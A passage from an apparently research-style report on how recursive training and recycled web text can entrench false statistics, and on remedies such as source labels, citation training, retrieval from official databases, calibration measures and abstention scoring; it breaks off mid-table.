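Take the heights of 100 people and describe them by their average and their variance, a measure of spread. These two numbers are a very simple model. Use them to generate 100 artificial heights, discard the originals, and fit a new average and variance to the artificial ones. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) sets out the general form of this loop, in which each model sees only the output of the one before. With the standard estimate of variance, which divides by the sample size n, the expected result after t rounds is

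variance after t rounds = original variance × (1 − 1/n)^t

The variance shrinks because a sample's values lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one. With 100 artificial heights per round, 90% of the variance remains after ten rounds and 37% after 100. With a million per round, 99.99% remains after 100 rounds. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) likewise concludes that forgetting is slow in simple cases with many samples.

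Competing figures behave similarly. If 1% of texts give a certain figure, a random sample of 100 texts has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of missing it. A model trained only on a sample that misses the figure cannot recover it. Rare figures are the most likely to disappear, and a careful new measurement may be rare simply because few authors have repeated it yet.

#### Replacing the old text or adding to it

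Developers normally keep at least some human writing when they train a new model. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), who prevented collapse by keeping the original data and adding each generation's output to it.

Suppose that 60 of 100 pages give figure A and 40 give figure B. One convenient measure of variety is the chance that two pages picked at random, with the same page allowed twice, give different figures. Here it is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4², or 0.48. In each round, a model writes 100 new pages, choosing A or B for each page at random in proportion to their current shares. If the new pages replace the old ones, expected variety falls by 1% a round and reaches 0.18 after 100 rounds. If the new pages are added to the old ones, expected variety never falls below 0.47, because each batch is a smaller part of the total than the last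 and its random errors change the overall shares less.

In both versions, A's share drifts up or down at random, but its expected value stays at 60%. If replacement continues until only one figure is left, there is a 60% chance that it will be A, whether or not A is true. This form of collapse can therefore entrench a false figure, but only by chance, and the figure that starts out more common is more likely to survive.

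Research on mixtures of human and model-written text is less settled, partly because researchers use "collapse" to mean different things. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% model-written text can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, though the model could stop improving without losing any variety. *Context Collapse* also describes a critique arguing that many of the catastrophic scenarios depend on unrealistic training. By contrast, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical for stability.

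It also matters whether the developer starts each model afresh. In one experiment in *SIGMA* (2026), researchers generated new synthetic text in every round but always restarted training from the same base model. After 50 rounds, the output had become only mildly less varied. New commercial models usually start afresh too, so experiments that keep retraining one model may exaggerate the danger.

The variety of commercial models' answers started low but so far seems to be growing. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* finds that newer models make a wider range of claims than older ones, but still a narrower range than a web search returns. Giving the models retrieved documents widened their range of claims.

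### Factual accuracy after repeated training

A model can lose facts while still writing well. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, over successive generations on short passages from Wikipedia. Each generation wrote continuations of some passages, and this synthetic text made up 25%, 50% or 100% of the next generation's training text. After each round, the researchers asked the model 100 questions in each of five school and general-knowledge subjects.

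Accuracy fell first, while the model still gave answers in the right form. Keisha and colleagues call this the "confidently wrong" stage. With entirely synthetic text, this stage began within a few generations, and the answers later became incoherent. With 50% synthetic text, it began around the middle of the experiment, which ran for about 14 generations. With 25%, it began later still.

The paper illustrates the decline with a multiple-choice question about ancient Indian religion. In the 50% version, the model gave the right option a probability of 0.95 in generation 2, but by generation 11 it gave a wrong option 0.98. The original model had also answered wrongly, so the example does not show a simple decline. In the 25% version, the model moved from the original model's wrong answer to the right one and then back.

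Keisha's study had no version trained only on human text, so it can't show how much accuracy the model would have lost anyway. Such losses can be large. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026), a nine-billion-parameter model's score on a broad knowledge test fell by 4.4 percentage points after training on false statements about capital cities. Training on true statements in the same format lowered the score nearly as much, and the falsehoods accounted for only 0.3 points of the drop. The better evidence in Keisha's study is therefore the difference between the three mixtures. More synthetic text led to an earlier decline, although the amount of training was the same.

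When Keisha and colleagues used only passages about world religions, accuracy on that subject fell by 0.05 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.84 when they used general passages. They tested only one small model and one subject this way, and their results don't show whether successive generations settled on the same false figures.

### A toy model of one false figure

A false figure can spread and text on other subjects can become less varied, but either can happen without the other. The toy model below, created for this report, covers only the spread of a false figure.

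Suppose that, of 100 web pages about some quantity, 60 give figure A and 40 give figure B. In each round, a model learns the current shares and writes 100 new pages, which join the old ones. How the shares change depends on how the model turns them into answers.

| How the model answers | A's share at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the commonest figure | 60% | 80% | 87% |
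| Gives figures in proportion to their shares | 60% | 60% on average | 60% on average |
| Squares the shares, then rescales them to add up to 100% | 60% | 65% | 69% |

The first row is simple counting, since A goes from 60 pages to 160 out of 200 and then to 260 out of 300. In the third row, the probability of A in the first round is

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 / 0.52 ≈ 0.69

so about 69 of the new pages give A, and its share becomes 129 out of 200. Squaring isn't an arbitrary choice. If each figure is a single token, a sampling temperature of 0.5 has exactly this effect.

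Repetition alone therefore doesn't increase a figure's share of the pages. The share grows only if the model repeats the majority figure more often than it appears in the training data, as many real systems do. The results in the table don't depend on whether A is true. If B is the measured figure, its 40 pages are all still online after two rounds, but under the first rule they have fallen from 40% of the total to 13%.

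A's share grows even more if the 40 other pages are split among several figures. With four figures on 10 pages each, squaring raises A's share to 75% and then 82%. A popular round number could benefit in this way when sceptics and specialists each offer a slightly different replacement.

An invented figure can take hold more easily when nobody has published a figure for the same quantity before. If a model writes 43,700 on the first page to give a number, that is the only figure available, and a later model can learn it without seeing any others. But if the first model gives a different number on each of 100 pages, each figure has only a 1% share, and none is likely to dominate soon. Invented figures should therefore spread most easily when a model repeats the same guess, or when many pages copy an early one.

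#### What filtering, fresh text and corrections would change

Filtering out model-written pages would slow the growth of A's share but couldn't take it below 60%, because people wrote the first 60 pages. Suppose a detector removes 72.5% of the new pages, the rate Visokay and colleagues used for English, and no human pages. Under the rule that always gives the most common figure, A's share would reach 69% and then 74%, rather than 80% and 87%, and the model would still answer A every time. Filtering works better against figures that models invented, because a perfect filter would remove every page containing them. In practice, developers lack a settled way to judge a large unlabelled collection. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that the earlier studies of collapse it reviews provide no procedure for this.

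Fresh human writing helps far more when it contains new measurements, because they change the proportions. If people add 100 pages per round in the old 60 to 40 proportions, A's share under the same rule rises to 73%, then 76%, and can never pass 80%. If they copy the most common figure instead, A's share has no such limit.

Under this rule, the later a correction comes, the more pages it needs. Before the first round, 21 new pages giving B would make B the most common figure. After one round it would take 121 pages, and after two rounds 221. Once B has the majority, the model starts to reinforce B instead. Real systems change less abruptly, and if the correction is that nobody has measured the quantity, it gives the model no rival figure to copy. Withdrawing or editing the existing pages that give A would work better than adding new ones, but nobody controls all the existing pages.

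Experiments with real models support part of this. Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capitals and then continued training on text that didn't mention those countries. The unrelated text didn't remove the falsehoods. In one study, the number of prompts that produced the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals largely suppressed the falsehoods in direct answers.

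Decisions based on those facts didn't always recover. In the researchers' guessing game, a program picks a country's capital from eight cards using the model's yes-or-no answers. When false statements had replaced the true ones in training, the corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but the program picked it in only 10.8% of games, below the 12.5% expected by chance. Models that had never been exposed to the falsehoods reached 88.4% after identical training. When the false statements had appeared beside the true ones, which is closer to the situation on the web, the figure for corrected models was 82.7%. This experiment used a single model, so the effect may be larger or smaller in others. The result suggests that developers should test a correction on tasks that use the figure, as well as by asking for it.

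### Does recycled text entrench invented numbers?

No published study appears to have traced a statistic that a model invented onto the web and into new training text, then measured whether later models repeat it more often. Two experiments from October 2026 each cover part of this process.

Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, simulated small communities in which models write articles from texts that disagree about a fact. The experiment used 12 facts and four models. In every round, each writer received six texts that stated the false version and two that stated the true one. Each writer also received two more texts, which were model-written articles from the previous round in one branch and original texts in the other.

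By the last round, 92 of 96 articles contained the complete false claim when models read earlier articles, compared with 85 when they didn't. But only 14 endorsed it, down from 22, because the models had turned flat statements into reports of what others say. For example, one article about a NASA briefing held in Washington said that most community posts "place the event in Houston". The same could happen to a statistic, since a cautious sentence such as "some sources put the figure at 43%" still gives the next writer the number.

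The effect is small, amounting to seven articles, six of them written by one model, Kimi-K2.6. The false claim could not spread much further, because it was already in 85 of 96 articles without any recycling. Liu didn't retrain the models, so the experiment resembles an assistant searching the web more than a new model learning from it. When Liu edited the false detail out of the recycled articles, the models reproduced it about as often as before, because the other texts still contained it. Correcting one page may therefore achieve little while others still contain the claim.

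Tian and Rizoiu trained models on a false statistic. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related matters, and had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained versions of a Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, on corrected posts or on neutral text, then asked them for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

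Models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three after the corrected posts and one after neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the number as 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13, so the model had learned the story but apparently generated a new number for it. When the researchers asked directly how many people police had charged, the number of replies giving 183 fell from 22 of 48 to three as training went on, but by the end no version of the model gave the correct number, 24.

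A further test varied the number and the wording separately. Posts that said "arrests for arson" led models to mention such arrests in 58% of answers, even when the posts gave the correct count of 24. Posts that gave 183 but described charges rather than arrests led models to repeat 183 in 42% of answers, without any mention of arson arrests. A model can therefore learn the number without the wording, or the wording without the number, and a search for 183 would miss more than half of the false stories.

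People citing the 80% biodiversity claim kept the number but changed what it measured. Models may more often do the reverse, keeping the story and changing the number. If so, recycled text may spread a false belief that something is common or large without any one false statistic becoming standard. This is only a possibility, because the bushfire study covers one story and one generation of training. If people published the answers from that study, the next model's training data would contain the same story of mass arrests with four different numbers (183, 133, 18 and 13). Nobody has yet tested which number that model would give.

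## Linking figures to their sources, in training and in answers

Ordinary pretraining discards the origin of each document, so a model can learn a figure without learning who published it. Developers can restore some of that information by labelling the training text with its source, which mainly affects figures the model inherited from that text. They can also connect the model to an official database so that it looks figures up instead of relying on memory, which mainly replaces figures it would otherwise invent.

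### Labelling documents with their origin

In metadata conditioning, each training document begins with a label that describes it, such as its web address. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of web text. For the first 90% of training, each document began with its site's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org. The model learned to predict only the text, using the label as context. For the last 10%, the researchers left out the labels so that the model would also work without them. A version trained with labels throughout averaged only 50.3% on ten standard tests.

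The model whose final training phase had no labels averaged 56.7%. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% after training on the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the labels reduced the text needed to reach that score by a third.

The gain doesn't depend on the model recognising site names. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string, such as 7dsjuj3a-olp0, the average was still 56.7%. They conclude that labels help by grouping documents that belong together. They don't know whether the model learns which groups are more useful or only organises the text better.

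Labels can also affect a model's answers after training. The model got 60.9% right on a test of everyday knowledge when each question followed the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com. It got 54.7% right with no label and 53.6% with the address of an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. The researchers also improved scores with an address they had made up, factquizmaster.com. The model evidently responds to how an address sounds as well as to what a site has published, and how an address sounds is a poor reason to trust a statistic.

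The label has to be fairly detailed to reduce the amount of training text a model needs. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found a benefit from full web addresses but none from broad topics or a coarse quality score. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of educational web text and tested a finer quality score. With either that score or the web address, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. The score measures how educational a page is, though, so a clearly written lesson could score well even if it contains an unsourced statistic.

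Training with labels can make a model worse at handling short prompts. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial text generated from formal grammars. Models trained with labels were worse than those trained without them at identifying the type of document from a short prompt, but caught up when the prompt was longer. People usually ask for a statistic in one short sentence with no label.

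An older experiment came closer than any of these to testing whether a model believes one source over another. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, added random strings to fine-tuning text to mark how useful it was. In later fine-tuning, the models made more use of new text that carried the "useful" string, and the effect tended to be stronger in larger models. This may explain why naming a respected source made no difference in the experiment by Slocum and colleagues, since nothing in their documents taught the model that one source was more reliable than another.

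I doubt this would help much with the best-established unsourced statistics. Most figures in World Bank and UN reports are well founded, so a model that learned to rely on those publishers would also learn the 80% biodiversity claim more readily. Labels should work better against figures that circulate mainly on low-quality websites, such as the number of thoughts people have in a day.

### Teaching a model to name the document

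Source-aware training is more ambitious because it aims to teach the model to state which training document supports its answer. Khalifa and colleagues tested this in 2024 on 100,000 short documents about fictional people, using a model with 1.1 billion parameters. They gave each document an identifier made from pieces of the people's surnames. They then fine-tuned the model to cite identifiers for half the documents and tested it on the other half.

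Putting the identifier only once, at the start or end of a document, gave poor results, probably because the model linked it to the document as a whole rather than to each fact. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and, for 47.3% of those correct answers, ranked the right document first. But the repeated identifiers made the training text about 80% longer. A single identifier at the end also worked if the model recited the rest of the document before citing it.

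Each fact appeared in only one document, so the model never had to choose between an original and its copies. Linking facts to sources is harder in real collections. *Cite Pretrain* used Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly written documents, with titles as identifiers. After training with a title at the end of each passage, a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters had a citation precision of only 2.4% on questions about scientific papers, meaning that about one citation in 40 named the paper behind the question.

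The researchers then had other models write many practice questions about the documents. Some questions gave a document's title and asked for a fact from that document, while others required an answer and the titles of the documents that supported it. Precision rose to 32.6%. The practice material was seven times as long as the original text, but the trained model doesn't need to search when it answers.

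Repeating the documents didn't have the same effect. In a separate test, extra repetition raised the share of documents the model could name when given their full text from 27% to 75%. But when it had only a question and its own answer, its success rate fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. With the practice questions, it succeeded 95% of the time when given the full text and 54% when it had only the question and its answer. A model can therefore memorise which title belongs to which text and still fail to link individual facts to that title.

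GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored 93% for the accuracy of its answers about scientific papers and 0% for its citations. The citation comparison is harsh on GPT-4.1, because the software restricted the trained models to titles in the collection while GPT-4.1 could write anything. GPT-4.1 also graded the answers, including its own.

Even a correct citation might lead only to one of the many web pages that repeat the figure of 60,000 thoughts a day. It would still help readers distinguish this figure from one the model invented, and give them somewhere to start looking for its origin.

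### Filtering and down-weighting poor text

Developers already remove much of the worst text before training. In one test of further filtering, Gao and colleagues kept the 70% of a large pool of web text that a classifier rated best. The average score rose from 55.7% to 56.0%, and the score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, rose from 35.2% to 37.8%. The pool had already passed through the same kind of filter, so a first round of filtering could do much more. They also trained each model only once, so the 0.3-point rise in the average score is hard to interpret.

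A quality filter changes the model's preference between two answers only if it removes a larger share of the pages that give one answer than of the pages that give the other. Suppose 90 pages state that people have 60,000 thoughts a day and 10 explain that nobody has measured the number. If a filter removes half of each group, 45 of the remaining 50 pages give the false figure, which is still 90%.

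Down-weighting keeps the poorer pages but makes them count for less in training. If each of the 90 pages has weight w and the others have weight 1, the share of the false figure is

90w / (90w + 10)

Halving the weight of pages that repeat the figure only reduces their share from 90% to 82%. To bring it below 50%, the developer would have to give each of these pages less than a ninth of the weight of a page that rejects the figure. A general quality score is unlikely to differ that much between the two kinds of page, especially when the figure appears in polished reports.

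Some quality measures might even give higher scores to text with unsourced statistics. *TRACE* (2025) presents a small model that rates the reliability of web articles. Its training prompt states that a claim is more reliable if "transparent methods such as statistical data" support it. The designers presumably meant real data, but a model that rates only an article's text can't check whether an exact percentage came from a survey. A filter for unsourced statistics would have to look for a method or follow the references, which takes much more work than scoring the prose.

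### DataGemma and the first detailed test on statistics

In *Knowing When to Ask* (September 2024), Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues at Google tested whether a model could look statistics up instead. They connected the company's models to Data Commons, a free collection of more than 250 billion data points from the UN, census offices and other public bodies. They called the resulting models DataGemma and tried two methods on 101 queries they had written by hand.

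With interleaved retrieval, the model writes a figure from memory and, next to it, a question for the Data Commons database. Software picks out the quantity, the place and any comparison from the question, fits them into a template and fetches a value. The reader sees both numbers, with a footnote for the retrieved one. About 400 examples were enough to teach the models this format.

| | Model with 7 billion parameters | Model with 27 billion parameters |
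|---|---|---|
| Figures with a Data Commons value to compare | 366 | 114 |
| Data Commons value right | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Model's own figure right | 4.9% | 16.7% |
| Both right | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Both wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |

Looking figures up was far more accurate than relying on these models' memories, but about four in ten of the fetched values were still wrong. Most commonly, Data Commons returned a related statistic instead of the right one, often because it didn't have the right one. Occasionally the model's own figure was correct and the fetched one was wrong. This happened for 2.7% of figures with the smaller model and 7.0% with the larger one (the third row of the table minus the fourth).

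The results also leave out every figure for which Data Commons returned nothing. The paper states that only 23 to 24% of the models' questions got a response, although its counts suggest 46% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger one.

The second method fetches the data before the model writes its answer. A fine-tuned Gemma 2 model breaks the query into narrower questions, Data Commons returns tables, and a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, uses them to answer. In tests with two sizes of the Gemma model, 98.6% of 210 figures and 98.9% of 190 figures matched the tables. Without the tables, Gemini gave only 28 figures across all 101 queries, and 39% of them were accurate.

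The 99% measures how accurately the model copied figures. The evaluators compared each figure with the table the model had received, so a figure copied correctly from an outdated or irrelevant table could still pass. They judged separately whether the questions and tables suited the query, and the 99% doesn't include those judgments. This makes the comparison with 39% less direct than it looks.

The models were also less reliable when they drew conclusions from the figures. Between 6 and 20% of their inferences were wrong, for example because a country was missing from a top five. Others went beyond the data, such as the inference that a median age of 35 meant a large population of young professionals and families. Counting both faults, 28% of the smaller Gemma model's inferences failed, and 24% of the larger one's.

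Only 24 to 29% of the queries got an answer that used figures from Data Commons. For the rest, the most common reasons were that Data Commons lacked the data or that Gemma had generated incomplete or incorrect questions for it. Data Commons is especially likely to lack data for checking unsourced statistics, because census offices don't count things like people's thoughts.

People who knew nothing about the project then compared answers with and without Data Commons. They preferred answers with interleaved retrieval in 62% of cases for the smaller model and 76% for the larger one. They preferred answers that used retrieved tables in 92 to 100% of cases, though there were only 24 and 29 such answers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest that the raters liked answers with statistics. Four in ten of the values fetched by interleaved retrieval were wrong, so this fits the suspicion that raters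 reward exact figures whether or not they are right. But the Data Commons answers also had footnotes and different wording, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the numbers.

### Asking official databases in 2026

Connecting a model to official data has since become much easier. *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* (Shah, 2025) announced a server that lets AI agents query Data Commons through MCP, a common standard for linking models to outside tools. Google has run it as a free online service since February 2026 (Moscoe, 2026, *Access public data insights faster*). National statistical offices have begun to offer the same kind of access. The Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia's *MCP Servers* page lists connections to more than 1,000 tables for use with ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants. These announcements don't report how often an assistant gets the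 right figure.

The International Monetary Fund has tested ChatGPT without such a connection. Its staff asked for growth rates in the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest edition of the Fund's *World Economic Outlook*. Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026) quotes the results. ChatGPT was right 34% of the time when the staff repeated the request ten times in one conversation, and 17% of the time in ten separate conversations. These percentages presumably refer to individual growth rates, since marking ten whole tables right or wrong would give only multiples of 10%.

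ChatGPT did no better when it had the publication itself. Its accuracy was 14%, although the staff made only five requests in this version of the test. Some of the wrong numbers may have come from an earlier edition, since the Fund revises its growth rates.

The Fund's solution is for the model to write only a query, while the official database supplies the number. *StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026) states that this delivers the exact published figure "every time". That is plausible for the copying step, but if the model queries the wrong series, the system will return an exact but wrong figure.

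*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) measured how often this happens. In September 2026 Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs to answer 30 questions from the databases of Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The questions included gaps between men's and women's unemployment rates and rankings of countries. An answer counted as exactly right only if the data selection, values, unit and format were all correct. Necula ran each question three times under each of four sets of conditions, for 90 runs per set.

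| Help and number of attempts | Program ran | Answer exactly right | Wrong answers among programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and name of the dataset, one attempt | 78.9% | 27.8% | 64.8% |
| Also a guide to the dataset's codes, one attempt | 76.7% | 51.1% | 33.3% |
| Guide, up to three attempts with error messages | 100% | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| Guide, up to three attempts without error messages | 96.7% | 76.7% | 20.7% |

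The guide to the codes made the clearest difference. Eurostat's tables use short codes for age groups, units and types of measurement, and a program with the wrong code can return a plausible number. The guide reduced the number of runs that selected the wrong data from 39 of 90 to four.

Further attempts also helped, but telling the model what had gone wrong made no measurable difference. The gain of 25.6 points overstates the effect of retrying. The last three versions began with the same prompt, yet the first attempt was exactly right in 46, 55 and 59 of the 90 runs respectively. Retries added only 14 right answers (16 points) in the third version and ten (11 points) in the fourth. The rest of the gain came from better luck with the first attempt.

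The system retried only when a program failed to run or produced output in the wrong form. It did not retry when a program ran smoothly but returned the wrong statistic, which is why about one in five runnable answers was still wrong. Not all of these answers would have misled a reader. In the third version, nine of the 21 wrong answers had the wrong structure, six the wrong unit, four the wrong values and two the wrong data selection. But Necula recorded only the first fault in each answer, so some may have had more than one.

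The instructions also affected the score. In an earlier run, Necula hadn't told the model how to label rankings and units, and the third version scored only 53.3%. The questions named the right dataset, which made the task easier than real use because users normally wouldn't do this. Necula had also switched off the model's reasoning mode, which may have lowered the score.

### When sources disagree

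When no official database contains a figure, an assistant has to rely on web pages, which may contradict one another. One remedy is to give the model information about each source along with its text. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models two sources of very different quality with slightly different answers to the same question. No model consistently chose the better source.

*Whose Facts Win?* found that models generally preferred facts from more credible types of source. But repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference, much as repetition does in a citation chain. The researchers reduced the problem by combining a special kind of fine-tuning with a prompt that mentions credibility. They warn that real search results would be harder to handle, because software can't easily tell a copy from a second, independent report.

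Models also give too much weight to advice from sources that deserve none. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered questions with four options after reading that a predictor had chosen one of them. The prompt stated how often the predictor was right. If that rate is r, and the predictor otherwise picks a wrong option at random, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the predicted answer by

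3r / (1 − r)

At 25%, the factor is 1 and the prediction carries no information. At 0%, the factor is 0, so the model should rule out the predicted answer. Both models still shifted substantially towards that answer at 25%, and even at 0%. So a warning that a website is unreliable may not stop its figure from influencing the answer.

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists choosing between conflicting sources as an open problem. It notes that some experiments reward a model for following whatever text it receives, while others reward it for rejecting misleading text. A better test would ask the same question with a genuine update, with a plausible but false one, and with too little evidence. It would also vary the source separately from the wording.

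### Checking a figure against the page it cites

An automatic checker splits the finished answer into separate claims and extracts each claim's number, unit, place and date, along with what the number measures. It then finds the matching passage or table cell in the cited source, allows for rounding and different units, and labels the claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned.

One of DataGemma's answers shows why comparing the digits isn't enough. When asked whether the world's use of renewables had increased, the model wrote that renewables "now provide over 18.71%" of global energy consumption. The footnote cites "Global SDG Database, 2021", the UN's data on its Sustainable Development Goals. If the database gives 18.71% for 2021, the digits match but "over" is wrong. The word "now" describes a figure that was three years old when the paper came out.

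A source's reputation can also distort a checker's verdict. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) gave models claims with a set of evidence, then swapped the labels that marked sources as highly or poorly reliable while leaving the text unchanged. The researchers wanted the labels to affect a model's confidence and its decision to search further, but not its verdict on what the evidence supports. Confidence and searching changed as intended in 49 of 50 comparisons, but some verdicts also flipped.

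Extra training on examples with swapped labels reduced these flips by 7 to 35% in four of six tests of a small model, with no loss of accuracy. The study covered factual claims in general, but its approach would also suit statistics, because a UN label makes it reasonable to expect that someone measured the figure but doesn't prove it.

A checker also needs to know whether the source is still valid. The OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) cites a test by Thelwall and colleagues in which ChatGPT assessed 217 retracted articles thirty times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned the retraction. The OECD warns that a discontinued or superseded statistical series could keep circulating in the same way. A figure can also reach the user without its revision notes or a description of the method.

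### Following the link to a method

DataGemma's footnote correctly links the renewables figure to Data Commons, but the address is the site's home page, so a reader who follows it still has to find the right series. A checker that found the series and saw 18.71% next to 2021 could confirm that the figure is in the database, but would still have to find out how it was produced.

To find that out, the checker would have to go from Data Commons to the UN database, and then to the documentation for the series. The documentation should define renewable energy, explain whether consumption means all energy or only electricity, name the agencies that supplied the national data, and describe how the compilers filled gaps. If it does, the checker can stop there, because a specialist could judge or repeat the calculation, even though the original measurements may lie several steps further back.

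The same procedure gives a different result for the 80% biodiversity claim. A link to the World Bank report would pass the first check, but the chain of citations behind that report doesn't lead to a measurement.

A checker should record where a figure's chain of citations ended as well as whether the link worked. The chain may end at a description of the method that produced the figure, a document that gives no source, a page that the checker couldn't open, or a page that it had already visited. Only the first shows where the figure came from, so in the other cases an assistant shouldn't present the figure as a measured fact.

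## Training models to withhold figures they do not know

When an assistant finds no source for a figure, it can still give a figure from memory. Developers can train it to withhold the figure instead, but this works only if the assistant's confidence is a good indicator of whether the figure is right.

### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses two common measures, and lower is better on both. To calculate the calibration error, a tester groups the answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average of (q − a)², where q is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong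 one.

Suppose a model gives 20 statistics, ten at 90% confidence and ten at 60%, and gets six right in each group. Then

calibration error = ½ × |0.9 − 0.6| + ½ × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.15

Brier score = (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9² + 6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 20 = 0.285

If a model gets 60% of its answers right and states 60% confidence every time, its calibration error is zero, but a user can't tell from its confidence which figures are right. Its Brier score is still 0.24, because that score reaches zero only when a model states 100% for every right answer and 0% for every wrong one. Calculating either measure requires the true answers, so neither can test a model's confidence in a figure that nobody has measured.

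### Intervals around a figure

A model can express its uncertainty about a number as a range. The share of its ranges that contain the true value is called the coverage. If a model's 90% intervals are well calibrated, their coverage is 90%.

A model could get perfect coverage by always answering "between minus infinity and infinity", as *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of numerical forecasts, points out. Testers therefore also use the Winkler interval score, which penalises width:

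score = width + (2 / α) × distance from the interval to the true value

Here α is the share of misses allowed, 0.1 for a 90% interval, and the distance is zero if the interval contains the true value. Lower scores are better. If 63.4% of a country's households have internet access, an interval of 60 to 66% scores 6. An interval of 62 to 63% scores 1 + 20 × 0.4 = 9 because it misses the true value by 0.4 points.

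The confidence intervals that models give are usually much too narrow. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) asked small commercial models for rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Their 99% confidence intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time. Asking GPT-4o-mini for a higher confidence level made almost no difference, since its 90% intervals contained the answer 63% of the time and its 99% intervals 64%.

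Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 400 real statistics about health, personality and jobs. The researchers calculated the answers from raw data and chose figures that do not appear word for word in publications, so the models generally had to estimate. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44% of the time. Larger models did better, with 42.6% for Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Haiku 4.5, but more reasoning did not consistently help. Some questions were vague, which makes the test harsher than it looks. One asked what percentage of Germans are "extremely high in Conscientiousness", and a model that asked for clarification got no credit.

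In a small follow-up, web search increased Claude Sonnet's median error by 140% and Gemini Pro's by 77%. The exact figures were not online, so the searches may have returned related figures that misled the models.

A statistical correction called conformal prediction can widen the intervals after the model has answered. Hobor and colleagues used 30% of the answers to measure each error relative to the width of the model's interval. Suppose 95% of the errors are at most three times the width. If the model answers 40%, with an interval of 38 to 42%, the corrected interval is 40 ± 12, or 28 to 52%. In most cases the correction brought coverage close to 95%. But it requires known answers to similar questions, and the wider interval may be too vague to use.

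### A scoring rule that makes guessing costly

To stop tests from rewarding guesses, Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence target, t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is q, its expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t / (1 − t) = (q − t) / (1 − t)

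The expected score for answering is positive only when the model's probability of being right, q, is above the confidence target, t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 points at 75% (the 2025 preprint prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points at 90%. At the 75% target, a model that is 60% sure should abstain, because answering would earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it would earn 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average.

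Exams have used similar penalties, including older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the confidence target, and that developers should build these targets into the tests they already compete on. When the penalty is stated, the same model can adapt and do well at every target. Otherwise, a model that guesses freely will win under a small penalty and a more cautious one under a large penalty, and developers can keep arguing about which penalty is fair.

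The rule can also reward a less exact answer. Suppose a model is 30% sure that a figure is 63.1% and 85% sure that it lies between 60% and 66%. At a target of 75%, the exact figure earns −1.8 on average and the range earns 0.4. This works only if the grader accepts ranges. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that exact-match grading can reject a valid answer because it is not on the list of accepted answers.

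### Training models to abstain or state their confidence

Most recent methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The paper compared this with an older method that trains on example answers. For the older method, the researchers asked the model each training question 256 times and, if it was never right, used "I don't know" as the example answer. The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions, which the models answered without looking anything up.

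| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Llama 3.1 8B: wrong | Qwen2.5 7B: right | Qwen2.5 7B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
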